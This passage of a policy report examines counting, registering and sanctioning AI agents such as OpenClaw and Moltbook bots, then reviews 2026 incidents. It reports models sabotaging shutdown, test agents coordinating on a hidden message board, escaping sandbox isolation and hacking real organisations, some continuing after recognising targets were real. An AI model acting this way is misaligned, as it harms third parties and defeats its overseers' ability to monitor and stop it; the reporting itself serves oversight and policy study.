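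One such agent, Kip, belongs to Ben Welsh and runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. Kip has its own account on GitHub, where programmers share code. In September 2026, a post on its blog, *The Clawtributor* (Kip, 2026), announced that the OpenClaw project had accepted Kip's first fix.

Several companies can see part of what an agent like Kip does. If it uses a hosted model, the model's provider receives the text of its requests and can cancel the account. GitHub can see what the agent does there and ban it. The OpenClaw project wrote the program but doesn't run the copies, and anyone may modify the code. If Welsh moved the agent to a rented server, the hosting company could shut it down. If he ran a downloaded model at home, no model provider would be involved. Only the owner can both see everything the agent does and shut it down, and outsiders know who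 owns Kip because the blog names him.

### Counting installations

OpenClaw has a browser-based control panel. Many owners left it open to the internet so they could reach it from anywhere, which meant scanners could find it too.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys searched only for panels titled with the program's two older names, so it would have missed panels that already said "OpenClaw". Cruz's team probed the network port the program usually listens on every day from 27 January to 8 February. The team found more than 30,000 distinct installations, but this total is cumulative, and some may have been online for only a day.

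The number of installations found depends on the method, even within one report. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* found 24,034 by title and 40,214 by matching the panel's icon. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that those 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses. SecurityScorecard's summary also links 53,300 exposed installations to earlier breaches, which is more than the total it reports, while Infosecurity Magazine gave the number as 549. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reports that SecurityScorecard's live count later passed 135,000.

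By late March, the estimates were even further apart. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000 internet-facing installations. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that Censys confirmed 63,070 on 31 March, and that exposure had fallen sharply since February. The lower figure is the more credible count of live installations, because every installation counted had responded to a probe that day.

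None of these figures covers all OpenClaw agents, because a scan can't detect a control panel that its owner keeps private. Censys notes that many owners reportedly used Cloudflare's tunnels to reach their agents without exposing them, and that nobody had published a figure for how many. A regulator who relied on scans would have a decent list of owners who left their control panels exposed, but very little information about the rest.

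### Counting the agents on Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook should have been easier to count because the platform kept its own register. An agent could open an account with a single request, without logging in. Its owner then claimed the account by email and a post on X, which linked it to a person, or at least to an X account.

Moltbook left its database open, which exposed its register of agents to outsiders. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's 1.5 million registered agents had only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook did not limit how fast someone could register agents, and it did not check that an "agent" was an AI. The database also exposed the agents' keys, so anyone who found them could post as any agent. While the keys were exposed, even a correct link between an agent and its owner was poor evidence of who had written a post.

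The 35,000 email addresses in Wiz's report include those of 29,631 people who had signed up for early access to a different product, so the figure isn't another count of owners. That fits an early news report by Carrier Management (2026) that the leak had exposed the addresses of more than 6,000 owners.

Wiz concluded that Moltbook was largely "humans operating fleets of bots". Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found that only eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents' profiles had more than one agent. Both results can be true if most registrations had no owner attached. Wiz divided all registered accounts by the number of owners, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues examined about 108,000 profiles, nearly all with an owner's X account. Moltbook's figures support this explanation. In June, its homepage listed 2,895,874 registered agents, but owners had verified only 206,839, about 7%.

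The ratio of 88 to 1 therefore probably reflects mass sign-ups more than the habits of a typical owner. But Zerhoudi and colleagues go too far in treating every X account as a separate human. One person can open several accounts, and 71.1% of the X accounts had a default picture and no biography.

Another option is to count agents that have posted or commented, rather than registered agents. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found 184,909 by 6 October. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) had independently found 175,036 by 29 March, which means few new agents became active between those dates.

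| What is counted | Number | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 1.5 million, later 2.9 million | 31 January; 6 June |
| Accounts verified by an owner | 206,839 | 6 June |
| Agents that had ever posted or commented (De Marzo and colleagues) | 184,909 | 6 October |
| Agents active in the busiest week (De Marzo and colleagues) | About 124,000 | Launch period |
| X accounts linked to the profiles studied (Zerhoudi and colleagues) | 106,916 | 9 March |
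| Owners in the exposed database (Wiz) | About 17,000 | 31 January |

Even an active account might be a person typing. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two by timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompts it whenever they feel like it should produce irregular ones. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

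CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li treats accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. Li's classification could be partly checked after a 44-hour shutdown, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, compared with 36.9% overall.

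The test is clever but can't settle individual cases. A simple script can post on a timer without any AI, and an agent that decides at each heartbeat whether it has anything to add may post irregularly without human help. The distinction may also matter less for responsibility than it seems. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that human-written files set even a self-running agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, so its owner bears considerable responsibility either way.

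A more formal register can have the same problem. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, a system for registering agents on public blockchains. On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents. On Base, another blockchain, owners had registered 3,966 agents through batch transactions. While entries are cheap, their total is a poor measure of how many agents are working or how many people are behind them. Counting wallets doesn't give the number of people either, because one person can hold several.

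### Official responses and what happened next

China responded most forcefully, restricting the use of OpenClaw at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks in March 2026, citing risks such as leaked or deleted data. Meanwhile, local governments in several technology hubs announced support for businesses built around OpenClaw. Employers could enforce the restrictions without a count of agents by inspecting their own computers, but the restrictions didn't apply to private owners.

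The OECD's AI incident monitor recorded the exposed OpenClaw installations in February (OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026)). Its entries publicise problems but don't oblige anyone to fix them, and they don't represent the OECD's official views.

Police have since had a similar problem counting exposed consoles for ARTEX, an AI attack tool. In November, SecurityScorecard found 3,783, more than twice the FBI's count.

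Meta bought Moltbook in March. By then, the site had added a puzzle that an AI can solve faster than a human, though a human can pass the puzzle to an AI. Moltbook is still running, but De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of agents active each week had fallen more than tenfold from its peak. By October, only a few tens of new agents were becoming active each day.

OpenClaw has lasted better. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and a foundation now runs the project. It released version 2.0 in August, which is easier to set up according to TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026), and published another update in October (OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*). But Xiong and Zhang's *After the Party* (2026) found that both work on the core program and the creation of new skills had declined from their spring peaks.

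A government register set up in February would now be full of abandoned agents unless entries expired. Moltbook's shutdown gives an idea of what compulsory renewal might do. Li found that 75.4% of the accounts that had looked autonomous before the shutdown did not return during the study.

### What a register would have needed

A law requiring owners to register would have depended on voluntary compliance, since no authority had a list of owners. To enforce it, a government would have needed help from companies that the agents rely on.

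Model providers are the obvious place to start, because they bill their customers and can cut them off. A provider could require an agent ID before issuing an API key. In early 2026, this requirement might have reached a large share of OpenClaw agents through a few companies. Of the 1.5% of Moltbook agents whose profiles listed a model, 89% listed Anthropic's Claude, though this group is small and self-selected. But one key can serve several agents, and a provider may struggle to distinguish an agent's requests from those of other software without reading them closely, including any private emails in them. Owners can also switch providers. ZeroClaw, a program similar to OpenClaw, works with more than 70 of them, according to OpenAlternative's *ZeroClaw*.

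Hosting companies know who pays for each server, so they could have warned many of the customers whose control panels were open. SecurityScorecard found 45% of the exposed installations on Alibaba Cloud. Censys put the share at 30% or more, but said its view of the internet might exaggerate the concentration. Warnings from hosts would probably have done more good in February than a register, and more quickly, but they wouldn't have reached people running agents on laptops at home.

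App stores have less influence over OpenClaw because owners can install it directly from its public code. The project's skill registry, ClawHub, is a better place for safety checks, which would make agents safer without identifying them. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular 10% of skills received 46.93% of downloads, so reviewing those carefully would protect many owners. They caution against relying on a single security scanner's score.

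The services where agents act can have a lot of control over them. Moltbook's agents fetched a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and followed it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents mostly ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. Rate limits worked immediately, and a redesigned checklist in March halved the number of daily posts. Moltbook could do all this without knowing who owned the agents. However, an attacker who took over the checklist could have given instructions to thousands of agents at once.

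### Downloadable models and the accounts agents still need

Duties on model providers no longer work when the owner runs a downloaded model at home, because there is no access key to cancel and the developer can't recall the copies. Chinese developers have already adapted OpenClaw to work with DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. For such models, the developer's last reliable chance to prevent harm is before release.

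Hardware costs narrow this gap somewhat. The most capable downloadable models need expensive hardware, and an owner who rents it is dealing with a hosting company again. Smaller models run on a home computer but are less capable, and the gap will grow if they keep improving.

The better reply is that most useful tasks happen on somebody else's system. If Kip ran on a home model, it would still need its GitHub account to contribute code. A shopping agent needs a way to pay, and the bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity. The payment limits that know-your-agent schemes propose would therefore work whichever model the agent used. A bank can refuse a suspicious payment and contact the cardholder without knowing how many agents that person runs.

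This covers many ordinary owners but not an agent that uses stolen accounts, attacks computers without logging in, or pays in cryptocurrency. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 Ethereum addresses in Moltbook posts and comments, 3,529 of them with confirmed transactions. Creating such an address requires no identity check. The DFIR Report (2026) describes an operation that stole passwords and keys on a large scale. Its operator used OpenClaw in daily work. Investigators learned about the operation from a server left open to the internet.

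## Registering agents as companies that can be sanctioned

An OpenClaw owner can delete a misbehaving agent and start another in minutes, so it is hard to penalise the agent itself. Some legal scholars would make agents act through companies, which last longer and own money that a court can take. *How to Count AIs* (Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, March 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that humans own and AI agents run. Governments are considering similar ideas. Delaware has drafted a bill, and Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report that Argentina's Congress is considering one from President Javier Milei.

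### Why liability needs a stable unit

Arbel and his co-authors imagine someone in 2030 who asks an AI assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to test nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

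A court that wanted to penalise "the agent" would have to decide which of these programs the term refers to. The model is too broad a unit, because penalising every copy would also affect the agents of millions of uninvolved users. A single instance is too narrow, because it may already have ended, and an identical copy can continue with the same plan.

*How to Count AIs* uses twins called Anna and Betty to explain the problem. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, then Betty has no reason to behave. If the twins share all their aims, Anna can accept the punishment while Betty keeps the money. A penalty works only if it reaches everyone pursuing the same goal.

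It is hard to tell from the outside which programs share a goal. Two instances can behave alike for different reasons, and an update can change an agent's goals halfway through a job. In tests by Palisade Research, which Arbel and his co-authors cite, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy. Whether copies survive may therefore affect what a model does, but a court can't use these results to decide which programs to count together, because they change with a sentence in the prompt.

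One alternative is to hold only humans liable. Arbel and his co-authors note that even when a human could have foreseen the harm, that person may be bankrupt or abroad. They add that when a shop employee attacks a customer against all instructions, the law can punish the employee as well as the employer. *How to Count AIs* cites Desai and Riedl (2026) as wanting responsibility to stay with humans and the firms that deploy agents. Desai and Riedl argue that ordinary software design, such as a server that accepts only certain requests, may constrain agents more strongly than the law constrains people. They seem to be right about today's agents, since a spending cap limits an agent whether or not penalties would deter it.

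### How an A-corp would work

Suppose someone in Lyon wants an agent to let holiday flats. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. The owner registers an A-corp and discloses who owns it. The register gives it a unique number, and any later change of owner takes effect only once the public record shows it.
2. The owner puts money into the A-corp. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and face lawsuits in its own name.
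3. An AI manager receives the master key. Anything it signs with that key counts as an act of the A-corp.
4. The manager gives other agents limited tokens. One may answer questions from guests, while another may spend up to €100 on cleaning.
5. A bank or a guest's agent checks each token against the public keys in the register. It can also check published limits, such as a maximum contract value or an expiry date.
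6. If a booking goes wrong, the guest can sue the A-corp, and investigators can trace the token back to the master key and the owner.

The A-corp couldn't argue that one of its agents had exceeded its authority, because the law would recognise only the A-corp. This would be stricter than the rule for ordinary employers, who sometimes escape liability when an employee acts outside the job. It would also mean that a court never had to work out how many agents took part.

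Arbel and his co-authors also make the more ambitious claim that, over time, the surviving A-corps would each behave like a single agent with stable goals. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. Its manager would therefore share the master key only with agents that had the same goals, and give the others narrow tokens. Managers that chose badly would lose the money, and their A-corps would close. The law could influence the surviving A-corps by taking their money when they caused harm.

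This part of the argument is less convincing. It assumes the manager has lasting goals and depends on the A-corp's money to achieve them, but an owner could replace the manager with a newer model at any time. The paper concedes in a footnote that the owner might also withdraw all the assets and wind the A-corp up. An A-corp that harms people undetected also keeps its money, so survival is weak evidence that it obeys the law. The A-corp is more useful for identifying a responsible person than for giving software an incentive to behave well.

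### Who has to check the credentials

*How to Count AIs* argues that voluntary registration is unlikely to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car cannot check the AI's credentials beforehand, and a dishonest agent can present false ones. Money launderers would rather deal with anonymous agents, and even honest businesses may prefer not to pay for credential checks.

The law would require agents that take economically significant actions to act through an A-corp and present its credentials, and it would require businesses to verify them. Anyone who presented false credentials could face civil or criminal penalties, and a business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused. Unregistered agents would lose access to banks and payment systems. A lighter version of the law would apply only to areas such as finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and driving.

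Penalising businesses makes sense because authorities can find a bank more easily than an anonymous operator. But businesses often can't tell an undeclared agent from a human customer. Arbel and his co-authors say that people acting for themselves would face no new checks, but a shop that might have to pay for an agent's fraud would have a reason to make every customer prove they were human. Liability could be limited to cases where the shop had clear signs that it was dealing with an agent, though undeclared agents would then escape the rule.

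A-corps would also protect privacy less than a payment card does, although Arbel and his co-authors compare the two. A shop can verify a card without learning much about the cardholder. But they also want A-corp ownership to be transparent, and if the register is open to everyone, the shop could look up the owner. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe a design from an August 2026 workshop that protects privacy better. Like the intermediary that Chan and colleagues suggested, a third-party registry would keep the owner's name behind a pseudonymous ID. However, businesses could choose whether to check an ID, so the design lacks the compulsion that A-corps rely on.

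### Werbach's tiers, AULA and Delaware's draft

In *Agents, Inc*, Kevin Werbach (2026) proposes using incentives to encourage registration. Owners who register would get limited liability, though courts could remove it in cases of abuse. Above basic and standard registration, a third tier would require an agent's backers to post a surety bond, money available to pay for harm, and to adopt a Ricardian contract, which both people and software can read, to settle disputes. Operators who expect to cause harm have little reason to post a bond, so the plan would work best for businesses whose customers insist on one.

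*Law at the Speed of AI*, from November 2026, proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Under AULA, an agent is a registered object that belongs to an identified person or company. That person or company records the agent's authority in a form that software can evaluate. Before the agent takes any significant action, the software allows it, refuses it or refers it to a human.

The proposals differ in what happens if the letting agent starts taking deposits for flats that don't exist. Under AULA, software could refuse the payment request if the flat wasn't on an approved list. Under Werbach's plan, the bond could cover the guest's loss afterwards, and under the A-corp plan the guest could sue. Preventing the loss is clearly better, but it works only if someone has already written a rule for that case.

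The AULA proposal calls for registration to start early, partly because of agents that copy themselves. It cites a test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials, though the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy. Under AULA, businesses would refuse to sell computing power to an unregistered copy or buy its work, but the copy could still run on machines it had hacked.

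Delaware's plan is closer to the A-corp. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which has one owner and an AI agent as its manager. Approved businesses could test an AIC for up to 24 months under state supervision. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC would have to disclose its owner's name, its registration number, the test's end date and its limited liability. The draft's definitions seem to restrict these tests to transactions with organisations, which would keep consumers from becoming test subjects.

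The case for the plan, published in Fortune (2026), is that a legal form creates "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked the state's governor for documents about the plan on 26 October. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reports that nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature as of 19 November.

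| Plan | The agent's legal position | Main control | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp | Runs a company that humans own | Credential checks and lawsuits | The A-corp, and in some cases its owner |
| Werbach's top tier | Registered, with a bond behind it | Claims after harm | The bond first |
| AULA | Registered as belonging to a person or company | A check before each significant act | Whoever is liable under existing law |
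| Delaware's AIC | Manages a company with one owner | State approval and supervision | The AIC, though its owner isn't immune from damages |

None of these plans replaces oversight of the models that agents run on. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) treats frontier model registration and agent registration as separate systems.

### Who bears each sanction

A sanction may name the agent, but people bear most of the cost.

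| Sanction | How it works | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | A court takes money from the company or its owner | The owner; also creditors, if too little money is left to pay them |
| Frozen funds | A bank blocks the company's account | The owner, and suppliers waiting for payment |
| Suspended credentials | Banks and businesses stop accepting the agent's signature | The owner, and customers in the middle of a transaction |
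| Restriction | The agent loses some permissions or gets a lower spending cap | Mainly the owner, who loses some business |
| Deletion | The owner shuts the agent down, or the state dissolves its company | The owner and customers; hardly the software, if copies exist |

Restriction is often the best first response because it can stop the harmful activity without cancelling everyone's bookings. Suspension suits emergencies. Freezing an account helps preserve money for victims, but Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu warn that very strict limits on payments could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have little oversight and where nobody can reverse a payment. Deletion should wait until investigators have copied the logs, since it could destroy evidence of what the agent did.

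Delaware's draft covers some of these problems. Applicants must show that they can shut the agent down and plan how to meet its obligations to customers if the test ends early. But it gives officials a lot of power. The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary appoints, could suspend a business and dissolve its AIC if they had reasonable grounds to believe the business was about to break the rules. The business could appeal only to a committee that the Secretary chairs, and the state's usual process for judicial review wouldn't apply. This may be tolerable in a voluntary two-year trial, but a compulsory register would need an independent appeal.

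### What deterrence means for software

Fear of punishment is part of why people usually obey the law. Dyson, in *A critical and timely question*, argues that legal threats can't regulate AIs in the same way, because AIs don't fear death and their owners can copy or change them. Arbel and his co-authors reply that penalties can deter an agent that feels no fear, as long as it pursues a goal and recognises that losing money would make the goal harder to achieve. They have built an online simulation that lets readers change the legal penalties and see how language models respond.

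The simulation can show that models take account of a penalty when someone describes it to them. To be deterred, a deployed agent would also have to know the law, estimate its chance of getting caught and have something to lose later. An agent that exists for ten minutes to collect one deposit has no future business to protect. An agent that responds to penalties might avoid them by hiding evidence, which is a particular problem if it writes its own logs.

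For now, deterring an agent mostly means giving its owner a reason to control it, which is more reliable than trying to deter the agent itself. An owner who expects a fine can lower the agent's spending cap, switch to a better model or stop using the agent, and none of these steps requires the software to understand the law.

### When re-registration pays

A simple calculation shows how large a penalty has to be. Suppose the owner of the letting agent has it take deposits for flats that don't exist. Each fraud brings a gain *g*, and the authorities detect it with probability *p*. The owner then pays a fine *F* and spends *c* on a new registration, but keeps the deposit. The fraud doesn't pay when:

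*p*(*c* + *F*) > *g*

If the deposit is €50 and the authorities detect one fraud in five, *c* + *F* must exceed €250. That amount is what the owner can expect to earn from one registration, because an agent that continues until it is detected takes five deposits on average. With a €10 registration and no fine, the expected penalty is €2 per fraud, so each fraud earns €48 on average.

| Situation | What *c* + *F* must exceed |
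|---|---|
| Authorities detect half of frauds | €100 |
| Authorities detect one fraud in five | €250 |
| Authorities detect one fraud in five, and the owner must also return that deposit | €200 |
| Authorities detect one fraud in twenty | €1,000 |

A fine deters only if someone can collect it. If the authorities collect 30% of fines, and registration costs €10, the fine must exceed €800 to deter as much as a €240 fine that everyone pays. Limited liability causes a similar problem, because a company with €100 can't pay €240.

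Raising the registration fee would also work, but honest owners would have to pay it too. A refundable bond is fairer. At 4% interest, tying up €250 costs an honest owner €10 a year, while a dishonest one loses the whole sum. But agents that can handle more money should need larger bonds, because they can take more before anyone notices. If a thousand instances of one agent each take a €50 deposit on the same afternoon, they collect €50,000, far more than a €250 bond.

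Economists studied this problem long before AI agents. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick examined what happens when people can easily change their names online. Any newcomer might be a cheat using a new name, so newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they build a reputation. An entry fee lets others trust newcomers sooner, but keeps out people who would gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick also considered free pseudonyms that nobody can replace.

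All three approaches could apply to agents. New agents could start with low spending limits, their owners could pay a fee or post a bond, or each person could receive one permanent pseudonym covering all of their agents. The permanent pseudonym makes re-registration hardest and doesn't reveal the person's name to every shop, but it would let shops recognise the same person each time. Drake's IETF draft also makes re-registration harder, by tying each ID in its upper tiers to a separate physical device.

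Low limits for new agents help only if a good reputation is hard to fake. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) examined ERC-8004, a blockchain system that had recorded 530,266 agent registrations and 505,567 pieces of feedback by 1 September 2026. The feedback came from only 21,872 addresses, and all the feedback on one blockchain came from a single address. A cheat could therefore register a new agent and write good reviews for it.

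Linking registrations to verified people would make starting again much more expensive, because the authorities could refuse to register a known offender. The offender could still pay someone else to register as the owner. *c* would then be roughly what that person charges, which may be low if they face no serious penalty.

### Does a company shield its owner?

In February 2017, the European Parliament suggested that lawmakers consider making some robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. That year, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected in *Of, for, and by the People* that people could use artificial legal persons to protect themselves from liability, while victims would struggle to hold the robots to account.

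Others have since raised similar concerns. The law professor Lynn LoPucki, whom *How to Count AIs* cites, argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu also worry that people could shift liability onto agents, and point out that existing law may provide enough accountability. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a related problem that the legal scholar Noam Kolt identified. Owners' liability can depend on how much they control the agent, so they might reduce it by supervising less.

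One response is to require companies to hold enough money to cover losses. Under Delaware's draft, an AIC's assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or cash equivalents. The draft leaves the Secretary of State to set the amount. A minimum can cover predictable losses such as lost deposits, but it would be hard to set for an agent that can suddenly take on far more business or injure someone.

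Insurance could pay for larger losses, and an insurer would have a reason to inspect an agent's permissions and charge more if the agent is risky. Werbach expects registration to provide the information insurers need. But insurers have little experience with agents so far, and policies often exclude deliberate fraud, so victims of a dishonest owner might still need compensation from a bond or a public fund.

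Arbel and his co-authors would keep limited liability as the default for an A-corp's owners, partly to encourage registration. But courts could make owners pay personally if they gave the A-corp too little money, mixed its funds with their own, used it for fraud or ordered the harmful act. Owners could also be liable for their own negligence. If these rules proved insufficient, lawmakers could remove limited liability altogether.

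These are substantial protections, but they don't cover the case where a careful owner's agent does something nobody expected. Arbel and his co-authors think making the owner pay would be unfair and deter nothing, because the owner couldn't have prevented the harm. But an owner who has to pay for every accident might choose a safer agent or decide not to use one. If the owner doesn't pay, the victim, who usually had even less control over the agent, bears whatever loss the A-corp can't cover.

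Limited liability is therefore easier to justify between businesses that know the risk and choose to deal with each other, as in Delaware's proposed tests. When agents can injure strangers, owners should have to carry enough insurance to cover the likely harm or pay for any uninsured harm themselves.

### What police bodies have said

Europol, the European Union's police agency, has discussed autonomous systems mostly in forecasts. Its *EU Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) warned that fully autonomous AI could lead to criminal networks controlled entirely by AI. *The Unmanned Future(s)* (2025), from Europol's Innovation Lab, forecasts that police in 2035 will deal with thefts by drone and pedestrians injured by automated vehicles. It also warns that it could become harder to tell whether a humanoid robot's behaviour was intentional or accidental. These are scenarios rather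 than lessons from investigations, and the second report is about physical machines, which police can seize more easily than software.

In a fraud case, prosecutors usually have to prove what a person intended, so when an agent is involved, they need to know what its owner told it to do. Delaware's draft makes part of this easier by presuming that an agent intended its actions and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. The presumption could help a business that sues an AIC, but it doesn't show that the owner intended the harm.

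An A-corp would give police a better starting point in the letting fraud. The guest's payment record would contain the A-corp's number, which would lead police to the owner. The token would show which permission the agent had used, and police could ask the owner for the agent's instructions and logs. The investigation would be harder if a thief had stolen the key or the registered owner was only a front.

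Investigators also need access to records after the agent is gone. Delaware's draft would require businesses to keep their records for at least two years after a test ends, and would let officials share records they obtain with other agencies or with a grand jury that issues a subpoena. The public couldn't inspect the records submitted to the state, so a journalist who suspected that several AICs were running the same fraud would have to find evidence elsewhere.

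## The 2026 laboratory escapes and the oversight of developers

Putting an agent inside a company gives investigators an owner to start with. In the best-documented agent incidents of 2026, the developers themselves were running the agents. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their models could hack, and some of the agents under test reached the internet and broke into the systems of organisations unrelated to the tests. No customer was using these agents, so there was no careless user or dishonest deployer, the usual candidates for blame.

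### What happened

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got round both restrictions, starting on 12 May, when one agent left a note for others. Over the next weeks the notes grew into a shared message board. In July, agents stuck on a hacking test started looking elsewhere for its answers, and on 10 July they began breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

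Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI says that its own monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July and that its staff connected it to Hugging Face a day later. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July. California's attorney general, who has since sued, says OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

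OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI also had a monitor that reads the models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

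After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic looked for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found the cases within a day, and contacted Irregular and the victims on 27 July, though it could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

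The three Claude models involved behaved differently. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 acknowledged in its reasoning that the target was real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that its target was real, then dismissed it. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging because the newest model behaved best, but cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

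More cases followed. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during tests. OpenAI paused some training and tightened its security, but its agents escaped again in September. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that the security upgrades were insufficient. OpenAI's second training pause ended on 1 October.

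OpenAI now publishes incidents under its own disclosure framework. The first batch contained six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed in October. OpenAI rated two of those critical but took months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

There is no agreed total of incidents. California alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. The second figure is larger partly because it includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most of those incidents aren't known to have harmed anyone.

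### What a register of agents would have changed

A register would probably have done nothing to prevent the break-ins. The registers that governments have proposed cover deployed agents, and the agents that broke in were still being tested. Even if the law had required IDs for test agents, an agent that enters a server with stolen credentials has no reason to show its ID, so Hugging Face would still have seen an unidentified intruder.

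A register might have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. OpenAI would have had to mark its test traffic at a point the agents couldn't control, and even then the mark might have been lost, because the agents passed some of their traffic through other people's accounts. Marking would have worked better for Anthropic, whose models used an open connection and weren't hiding. But at least two of the victims didn't know about the break-ins, so they would have had no reason to check the register.

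The gain would be clearer in cases that no company has claimed. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found agents misusing several federal and state government websites in the United States. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) quotes Transluce as saying that some of the activity was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". If every large developer kept searchable records of what its test agents read and did, an affected agency could ask each developer whether the agent was theirs. This resembles the tracing method in *Who Owns This Agent?* more than a public register, and it wouldn't expose customers, because test agents don't have them.

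Hundreds of agents running on two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so penalizing them individually would have made little sense. The closest thing to a sanction was OpenAI's decision to deactivate and encrypt the research model, which affected all its copies at once. Some agents had come across the message board and declined to join in, and any of these that ran on the research model were deactivated too.

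A simple, shared internal register of tests would have been more useful. In June, the people who handled the security alert apparently didn't know what another team had seen in May. If the register had listed each test's model, intended limits, earlier warnings and the name of someone who could stop it, they might have made a different decision. OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a run. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are now expected to pause the activity.

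### The EU's powers over model developers

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, separately from the products built on them. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

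The cases of OpenAI and Anthropic are the first serious test of these powers. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the material insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office was asking developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Its questions include whether models run in environments they can't escape.

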